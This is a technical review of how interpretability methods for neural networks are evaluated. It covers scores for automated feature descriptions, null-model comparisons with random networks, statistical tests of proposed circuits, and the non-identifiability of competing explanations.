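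### Which scores fall when a description gets worse?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They started with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
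| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both "animal" and "pet" have perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision. Only "pet" has a perfect score on the overlap measure, which divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do either.

Two tests extend this idea to real neurons. One randomly removes half of the cases that the correct description covers, which makes it too narrow. The other adds random wrong cases until the description covers twice as many, which makes it too broad. A usable score should drop in both tests. Five of the 18 scores passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap measure, and the area under the precision-recall curve. When the description became too broad, correlation fell for over 99 per cent of neurons. With top-and-random sampling, the usual way of choosing excerpts, it fell for only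 60 per cent, which makes an otherwise usable score unreliable.

Most of the failures occur because features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description covers those ten and ten others. Half of what it covers is wrong, and its F1 score is 0.67. But its accuracy is 99.9 per cent, because nearly all the texts are inactive and the description correctly excludes all but ten of them. Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that an active text ranks above an inactive one, with ties counting half. Here the AUC is 0.9995.

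This matters for detection, which researchers often report as an AUC or as accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts. If the judge accepts 95 per cent of the active excerpts and 2 per cent of the inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is 96.5 per cent. But if the feature is active in one excerpt in 1,000, the judge will rightly accept 95 of 100,000 ordinary excerpts and wrongly accept 1,998. Fewer than one in 20 of the excerpts it accepts as fitting the description activate the feature. Some of those errors may be the judge's fault, but the detection score doesn't indicate how many errors there are.

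Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They measured how well each score ranked correct neuron-description pairs above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best at 0.88, while recall reached 0.67 and correlation computed with top-and-random sampling reached 0.66.

They describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient. For the "Saturday" feature, for example, correlation gave a higher score to the description that left out "Sunday", even though correlation passes both tests. The test for narrow descriptions deletes cases at random, whereas an explainer shown only the strongest excerpts leaves out the weak cases in particular.

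Choosing every test excerpt at random can also fail, because a rare feature may not be active in any of them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90 per cent chance of containing no active token, in which case the test cannot show whether a description is right about either Socrates or Los Angeles.

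### Inactive texts that nearly fit

An easier way to expose a broad description is to choose inactive texts that resemble the active ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* and report that these "close negatives" refute wrong descriptions more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. For the "Saturday" feature, the close negatives would be sentences that mention weekdays. On a test of five active excerpts and five random ones, the description "days of the week" scores ten out of ten. If weekday excerpts replace the random ones, it scores five.

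A score from close negatives depends on how close the negatives are, so two studies that choose them differently will get different scores for the same description. For the same reason, the score doesn't estimate how often the description is wrong on ordinary text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids part of this problem by reporting detection scores for random and harder negatives separately.

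Close counterexamples matter most for labels for abstract concepts. A feature may seem to represent reasoning when it responds only to something that often accompanies reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* describes reasoning texts that strongly activate such features and altered versions that suppress them. It also reports a small experiment in which steering with the features barely changed benchmark results. It concludes that sparse autoencoders can favour simple correlates of reasoning over reasoning itself.

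### Four measures instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score each description in four ways.

- *Clarity* is high if new sentences that a language model writes from the description activate the feature more than random text does.
- *Responsiveness* is high if natural texts that fit the description activate the feature more than texts that don't.
- *Purity* is high if the strongest activations occur only on texts that fit.
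- *Faithfulness* is high if changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

The separate measures help locate a fault. One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". The description scored high on responsiveness and purity because the texts that activate the feature do mention belts. It scored low on clarity because a language model asked to write about belts doesn't usually produce that idiom.

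High simulation scores did not guarantee good results on the other measures. Puri and colleagues took published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and examined the 10% with the highest simulation scores. These were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and their purity was below average.

They also compared the neurons of Gemma-2-2b with SAE features from the same model, using descriptions produced in the same way.

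| Measure | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Measures differ on which units have the better descriptions. Huang and colleagues could not change behaviour through any single neuron, which is consistent with the near-zero faithfulness of neurons. Results on dictionary size also conflict. Puri and colleagues found lower clarity, responsiveness and purity in an SAE with about 65,000 features than in one with about 16,000. Paulo and colleagues, using mainly detection and fuzzing on other SAEs, found that larger dictionaries scored higher.

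Faithfulness takes the best result from several intervention strengths, so luck can inflate it, just as it inflates the score of the best description chosen from many. It also misses neurons that suppress a concept. Purity is unstable for single features. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random choice of active examples accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in purity scores in both models they studied.

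### Checking 50 descriptions by hand

In a project reported in 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the descriptions of the first 50 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and found that 19 of them (38 per cent) failed at least one of their criteria. The descriptions came from Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as explainer.

| Fault | Descriptions |
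|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the feature is mainly about the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One factual error was the description "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". Excluding the three unclear descriptions, which were technically correct, 16 of the 50 (32 per cent) misdescribed their feature. Because the sample is small, the 38 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A stronger explainer might also do better.

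The researchers then tested whether better descriptions would score higher. Interpretability specialists tested prompts and steered the model, then wrote their own descriptions of 27 features. These averaged 58 per cent on detection, compared with 85 per cent for Delphi's. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent, while the specialist's, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 per cent.

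Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the judge makes mistakes when descriptions contain qualifications. Weaker activations make up more than 98 per cent of all activations and are much noisier than the strongest ones, so a description that covers them needs more conditions and is harder to apply. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers called the specialists' descriptions better using the same criteria the specialists had followed in writing them, so some of those descriptions may actually have been worse. Testing the judge would require features whose correct descriptions are known in advance.

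Scores agree more closely with human ratings when the raters do the same task as the judge. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Because the raters judged only the fit to those excerpts, they would not have noticed cases the description missed or an effect on the model's output.

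### Are imperfect labels good enough for search?

Defenders of these methods can reply that a label needn't be correct to be useful. A researcher with 100,000 features can't read about them all, and labels that are often right narrow the choice to a few dozen worth testing. Huang and colleagues accept that OpenAI's descriptions can help people explore hypotheses, as long as users know the error rates. Paulo and colleagues recommend using scores that take little compute to find features with bad descriptions, so that someone can refine those descriptions.

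The agreement with human raters supports this use, although the cheapest method is among those that agree with them least. It compares numerical representations of the description and the excerpts, and costs about 50 dollars per 100,000 features. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the human ratings.

Van der Ben and colleagues got less encouraging results when they repeated the scoring of about 250 features with different random draws of active examples. The average score was fairly stable, but the ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Differences between features that persisted across draws accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7 per cent in the other, and for about zero per cent of the variation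 in simulation scores.

Averaging detection scores over several draws would make them more reliable. By the standard formula for repeated measurements, raising those shares to 75 per cent, which van der Ben and colleagues class as good reliability, would take about 14 draws in the first model and 40 in the second. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, describing and scoring 100,000 features 14 times would cost about 8,500 dollars instead of 600. A research group could afford that, and a single scoring run is a poor basis for choosing individual features.

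Filtering features by score can also discard ones worth keeping. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores, so features with poor descriptions of their inputs tended to be a little easier to describe by their effects. A researcher who searched the labels for "reputation" could miss the feature that makes Gemma write about reputation. Zhang and Wang found that the features that contribute most to a model's activations are systematically harder to interpret, so errors may be concentrated in the descriptions of features where they do the most harm.

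None of these studies counted how often a search by label leads a researcher to the right feature. Such a count would test the defence directly, and it would have to include the relevant features the search missed.

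## What do interpretability methods report when there is nothing to find?

Dwork and colleagues' classifier was 63 per cent accurate on labels decided by coin tosses, so the margin over 50 per cent had to come from the analysis itself. Researchers can check an interpretability method in the same way by running the entire analysis on a *null model*, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. If the analysis still produces an explanation, a similar explanation of the real system is weak evidence for the mechanism. Researchers can run this check without knowing the right explanation of the real system.

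### The dead salmon

In the best-known null model, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divides the head into small blocks called voxels, and the standard analysis tests whether the signal in each one rises while a photograph is shown. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at a threshold of p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

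About eight voxels would pass that threshold by chance alone. The software also blurs the image before the test, which correlates neighbouring voxels, so false positives tend to cluster. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much looser thresholds.

Statisticians already knew about this problem, but many neuroscientists thought that a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size gave enough protection. In the full article that followed their conference poster, Bennett and colleagues counted how many studies made a proper correction. They found that 193 of 260 relevant *NeuroImage* articles from 2008 did (74 per cent), but only 9 of 42 posters at one conference session.

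### A language model that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the test on the language model BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the layer's principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, correlated with the review's sentiment. Some did at the usual 5 per cent threshold, but the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they don't expect the correlations to survive such a correction.

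Their second result is harder to dismiss. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to read some property from a network's activations, on the random BERT. The probe predicted sentiment better than chance, even on sentences outside its training set. The random BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, but it turns the same word into a similar random pattern each time, so the average of a review's patterns still reflects which words it contains. The probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" tends to occur in bad reviews.

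The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail.

- *Estimation error*: the result would change with other texts or another random seed, or the researcher did not correct for multiple tests.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a label with one concept has to describe a polysemantic neuron.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
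- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: the researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations, for example, and concludes that the network computes sentiment.

The correlations in the random BERT are estimation errors, which a standard correction removes. The probe's accuracy is real and misleads only if it is taken as evidence of learning, a mistake that comparing the trained network with a random one reveals. This comparison does little to resolve non-identifiability, because a trained network can outperform every null model and still have several incompatible explanations.

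### Descriptions of features in random transformers

The largest test of this kind for machine-written descriptions is by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of the model at each size.

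| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they stood before training began |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | All weights, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix preserved |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, except for the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Noise control | The input: every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, which the trained weights then process |

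Each autoencoder had a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activations, with 32 features active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 features from each and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score descriptions of them, mainly by fuzzing. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing curves of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored further below the trained one.

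Chen found that fuzzing can be easy to pass without reading the description, but detection scores were also similar for trained and random models. The scores remained similar when the autoencoders were trained on more data. Even an obviously poor autoencoder, with a dictionary only twice as wide as the activations and four active features, produced descriptions that scored about as well as the others, although it reconstructed Pythia-1B's activations much less accurately.

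Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. In one, description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In the other, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite both studies, suggest that text is unusual because a single rare word often has a meaning of its own, whereas a useful idea in chess, such as a fork, need not be rare or tied to one symbol.

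### What a random network still contains

A random network still processes real text, and its activations depend on that text. Suppose the vector x for a token equals Dz, the sparse form that an autoencoder looks for. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The random layer changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the strengths z unchanged, so each feature is active on the same tokens. An autoencoder can therefore find sparse features after the layer for the same reason as before it. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, which sometimes made the activations sparser in small simulations by Heap and colleagues. Their work leaves open whether preserving existing sparsity or adding to it matters more in a full transformer. The noise control gives a token a new input vector each time it appears, so there is no consistent pattern to find.

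The features from the random models fit this account. One from the random 6.9-billion-parameter model is most active on "Stark", in texts about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. The explainer described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, though the word "Stark" would have covered all three examples. Another feature, from the model before training, responds to "papers", and its description names that word.

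Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens by calculating its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of log 8, or 2.1 nats. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones.

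The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone does not indicate an abstract feature. But only the trained model had a group of features that combined high entropy with good descriptions. In the random versions, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description tended to score.

An explanation can therefore score highly on a random network and still be correct. "The word 'papers'" correctly describes when that feature is active. The random transformer differs in this way from the salmon, whose voxels contained only noise. A high score shows that the description matches a pattern in the activations, but the pattern may come from the text rather than from training. A researcher who wants to know whether the network has learned a concept such as deception needs evidence that the pattern is missing from a random network.

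### Measures on which trained models do better

Other measures separate trained from random models more clearly. In an appendix to *SAEBench*, a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features on Pythia-1B and on the same model at step 0, before any training.

Probes that read the activations without an autoencoder were 94 per cent accurate on the trained model and 84 per cent on the random one. The tasks included identifying the language of a document, the topic of a news article and a person's profession from a biography. Much of this information is still present in the activations of a network that has learned nothing, presumably because the choice of words reveals so much.

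The autoencoders themselves showed larger differences. In *sparse probing*, the probe may use only one or a few features, so it does well only if the autoencoder has isolated the concept. The trained model's features did significantly better than the random model's, which were close to or worse than individual activations. The trained model's features also did clearly better on a test of removing a false association. In one version, a classifier learns from biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researchers then switch off the features most closely linked to gender and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on profession recovers.

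The random model scored higher on one measure, targeted probe perturbation. This measure tests whether switching off the features linked to one class, such as dentists, worsens only the probe for that class. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because the score measures changes in accuracy and the random model's probes were much less accurate to begin with.

Descriptions of the trained model's features scored only slightly higher than descriptions of the random model's features. Karvonen and colleagues used a form of detection, while Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why they found a difference when Heap and colleagues found so little. The benchmark also normally scores 1,000 features per autoencoder instead of 100, so it can pick up smaller gaps. In both studies, description scores were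 among the measures least affected by training.

### Random dictionaries for a trained network

An autoencoder can also produce good descriptions of a trained network without having found the network's own features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by keeping the network and making part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In one variant the encoder stays at its random starting values, and in another the decoder does. In the third, called soft-frozen, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

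The main experiments used a layer of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 features. The soft-frozen variant performed close to the fully trained autoencoder on all four measures and slightly outperformed it on one.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations that it reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Judge's accuracy, given the descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the single best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
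| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test changes features so that the model outputs, for instance, that Paris is in Japan. The score also depends on whether the model's other answers, such as that people in Paris speak French, stay the same.

These results are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they look, because a soft-frozen direction is far from random. In a layer with 2,304 activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. Training can therefore turn every feature substantially towards a meaningful direction.

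The fully frozen variants are stricter, and they did worse on most measures. They reproduced only about 0.6 of the variation in the activations and scored around 0.6 on editing. The exception was probing, where in one setting the autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Testing on held-out text does not expose such a match, because a random direction that happens to lie near the concept's direction is still near it on new text.

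The frozen encoder is the relevant comparison for descriptions, because a description is meant to capture when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the other two variants train the encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had descriptions that gave the judge an accuracy above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The description score is therefore sensitive to whether the encoder was trained, although 30 per cent is a lot for activation patterns fixed at random. One reason is that the network itself was trained. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise found that random directions in a trained BERT looked as meaningful as its neurons.

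Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real network, so the percentages may not apply to real networks. But the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reproduce activations well while missing most of the features that generated them.

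### From a null model to a p-value

A researcher can turn the comparison into a formal test by running the analysis on B null models and counting how many score at least as high as the real network:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the real network is no different from the B null models, it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is also the smallest p-value the test can give. Suppose the descriptions of a trained network have an average detection score of 0.80. If none of 20 random networks reaches that score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two do, p is 3/21, or about 0.14. A comparison with a single random network can never give a p-value below 0.5, however large the difference in scores.

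Researchers need many more null models if they test features one at a time. For 10,000 features, the strictest correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of at most 0.000005 for each feature, and therefore 199,999 null models. The test is more practical for a single figure, such as the average score of a whole dictionary, but each random network still needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each of theirs on one GPU, so training 20 would take about ten days.

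*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists null models that need less compute. Each keeps some part of the original system, and a good result means something different for each one.

| Null model | What it suggests if the real network does better |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The result depends on training |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The layers add something to what the word vectors contain |
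| One block of layers random | That block contributes |
| Partly trained model | Later training contributes |
| Activations rotated at random | The result depends on particular neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The activations are related to the concept |

The wrong randomization can make the test useless. Rotating the activations preserves all the information that an ordinary linear probe uses, so the probe's score doesn't change and p is always 1. Shuffling the labels can make the test too easy to pass. The probe on the random BERT would pass it, because that model's activations are related to sentiment.

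The model before fine-tuning is a natural null model for studying something that fine-tuning added. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models with deliberately planted quirks, uses the base model as a reference. It omits sparse autoencoders from its main results because a "high noise floor" on prompts unrelated to the quirk left little valid signal.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the formal test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 sentences much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and a test can fail to detect a real difference.

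In the second task, identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it can be inferred from the word alone, as with "the", which is always an article.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, although the paper describes the improvement as slight. The random networks' scores varied so little that even a small gap was highly significant. Reports of a p-value should therefore include the size of the difference.

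### Random circuits as a comparison

For circuits, the researcher can keep the trained network and compare the proposed circuit with random ones from the same network. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed tests of this kind and applied them to six published circuits. They treat a circuit as a set of connections between components. To run a circuit alone, they replace the signal on every other connection, either with zero or with its value on an altered text. For example, one circuit continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 leaves the rest of the sentence intact but removes the need for a number that high.

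Three of the tests are strict. *Equivalence* requires that the circuit and the full model each outperform the other 40 to 60 per cent of the time. *Independence* requires that the network's performance without the circuit be unrelated to the full model's. *Minimality* requires that every connection in the circuit matter. To set the threshold for mattering, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing a connection from one of them. These presumably useless connections serve as the null model.

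| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identifying the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (the year example) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two hand-built circuits are the reverse of a null model. Their mechanism is known to exist, so a test that rejected them would be faulty. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is less informative, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often a bad circuit would pass.

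The greater-than and indirect-object circuits were far from minimal. Removing about half the connections in the first, and about a fifth of those in the second, had little effect on how closely each circuit matched the model.

In a more lenient test, a circuit passes if it matches the model better than at least 90 per cent of random circuits do. With 100 random circuits and a 5 per cent significance threshold, it has to beat at least 96 of them. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits passed even against random circuits with 90 per cent as many connections as the whole model. However, a random circuit of that size can fail because it lacks a single essential connection. If a behaviour needs 20 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it has all 20 only 12 per cent of the time. Passing the test shows that a circuit's match to the model is not due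 to chance, but the circuit can still contain many useless connections.

Shi and colleagues also removed each of the four circuits found in trained models and compared the damage with that from removing random circuits of the same size. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could include parts of the proposed circuit, removing the one for Python documentation no longer did distinctly more damage.

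For the greater-than and indirect-object circuits, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened only when the removed signals were replaced with signals from altered texts, not with zeros. The measured importance of a circuit can therefore depend on what replaces the removed signals.

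## Can incompatible explanations of the same network all fit?

A circuit can outperform every random circuit even though other circuits perform just as well. An explanation is *identifiable* if the available evidence rules out the alternatives. The energy laws in Schmidt and Lipson's work were not identifiable, because any smooth function of the energy would have fitted the data equally well. Those alternatives were at least consistent about what stays constant, whereas competing explanations of a network can differ on which parts produce its behavior and what those parts compute.

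### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either unit alone would produce it.

Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by keeping some units and setting the rest to 0. The output is right for both inputs whether the researcher keeps only A, only B, or both units. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats them alike can break it, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Removing one unit at a time is also misleading, because the output stays correct without A and without B, so each looks useless.

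Forcing a unit to take an unusual value distinguishes between the candidate explanations. In the table, forcing a unit outside a circuit has no effect on that circuit's prediction.

| | X = 1, nothing forced | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
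| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every column, so preferring small circuits would have ruled out the right answer here.

This network is an example of *overdetermination*, in which several mechanisms are each sufficient for the behaviour. *Underspecification* means that more than one hypothesis fits the observations, which can happen even if the system has only one mechanism. For example, the restoring force on a pendulum is proportional to sin θ, but noisy measurements of small swings also fit a force proportional to θ.

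For underspecification, the paper recommends restricting the hypotheses, for example by penalising length or limiting how flexible a probe can be. For overdetermination, it recommends more varied interventions. Restricting the hypotheses may exclude the true one and leave a single wrong answer. Schmidt and Lipson's program, for example, could not have found the exact pendulum law once they had removed sine and cosine. Interventions help only if someone finds the ones that separate the paths. That is easy with two units but harder in a large network, where a backup path may be active only in certain contexts.

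### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the researchers to list explanations by brute force. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they tried every circuit on its own and kept those that made no errors. They labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. This gave 85 circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations. In the algorithm-first search, they started with a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They counted a placement of these values only if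 swapping them between inputs always changed the network's output as the formula predicted. They tried just two formulas and found 159 placements.

One neuron can fit several logic-gate labels because its activation can take many values, while a gate's output is only on or off, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. A network may have several such neurons, and each one multiplies the number of possible explanations.

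All 85 circuits reproduce the network's behaviour without error, so they pass the usual test of faithfulness. The 159 placements had also passed a test of minimality, but Méloux and colleagues did not require the circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with useless connections added. They conclude that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

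As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network on more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of labelled circuits from 107,000 to 285,000.

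These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. For one network, Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas out of 56 that fitted. One amounts to "not both, and at least one", and another to "not (both or neither)". These are logically equivalent, and they use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas add a redundant clause, like the (x − x) in x + (x − x). But it is still ambiguous which of two neurons supplies the value "at least one", since either could, just as A and B both carry X in the two-path network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions does not necessarily show where in the network each variable is.

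It is uncertain how far these results extend to large networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers had only three neurons each. Enumerating the circuits of a language model is not feasible.

They also consider the view that we don't need a unique explanation if the ones we have let us predict and control the network. Such explanations may be enough to predict its ordinary behaviour, but control is harder. Someone who believed the A-only explanation of the two-path network might try to disable the behaviour by removing A, but the behaviour would continue.

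### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The algorithm-first search relies on *causal abstraction*, in which a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its counterpart in the network have matching effects. Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and then Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". One algorithm for completing it records whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. If we replace that record with one from a sentence in which the giver was named first, the algorithm should answer "Kristi" instead of "Juana". Researchers make the corresponding swap inside the network and count how often its answer matches the algorithm's.

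A variable is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, to the activations, swap part of the result and convert it back. A program adjusts the map until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The map is normally a rotation, which only changes the axes used to describe the activations.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that each layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible answer. Because the activations then identify which inputs went into a swap, the map can act like a look-up table and send the result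 to a pattern that produces the required answer.

The problem also arose with maps learned from data. Sutter and colleagues tested the sentence task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but with the most flexible map, the algorithm matched it almost perfectly from the start. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely. In effect, a flexible map can learn the task itself. The algorithm has only one variable, but the map has many adjustable weights, which can hide information much as the digits of ω do in sin(ωx).

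Testing on new sentences with familiar names did not expose the problem. The score was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, so the map had learned something specific to the training names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the approach in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept the theorem and still regard such a match as a form of implementation, because it lets a researcher control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs, and one that relies on a contrived map probably won't. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered tasks, such as judging a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

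This defence fits the result with unfamiliar names, but it implies that a high matching score is not enough. Geiger and colleagues also emphasise that the maps were hard to learn, but this seems to be true of only one of the algorithms. In a separate experiment on comparing pairs of vectors, one algorithm stayed near 50 per cent even with the flexible map, while the other two matched almost perfectly in every layer.

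The problem remains even with only linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations. Suppose g records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. A second value, s, controls the verb, which is plural if s is positive. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 for both.

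We now define a new variable u = g + s and keep g as the other coordinate. For "man", u is −2, and for "woman", u is 0. If we copy u = 0 into the sentence about the man and leave g at −1, then s = u − g = 1 and the verb becomes plural. Copying u = −2 into the sentence about the woman leaves the verb singular. The map created the apparent link between a female subject and the network's choice of a plural verb.

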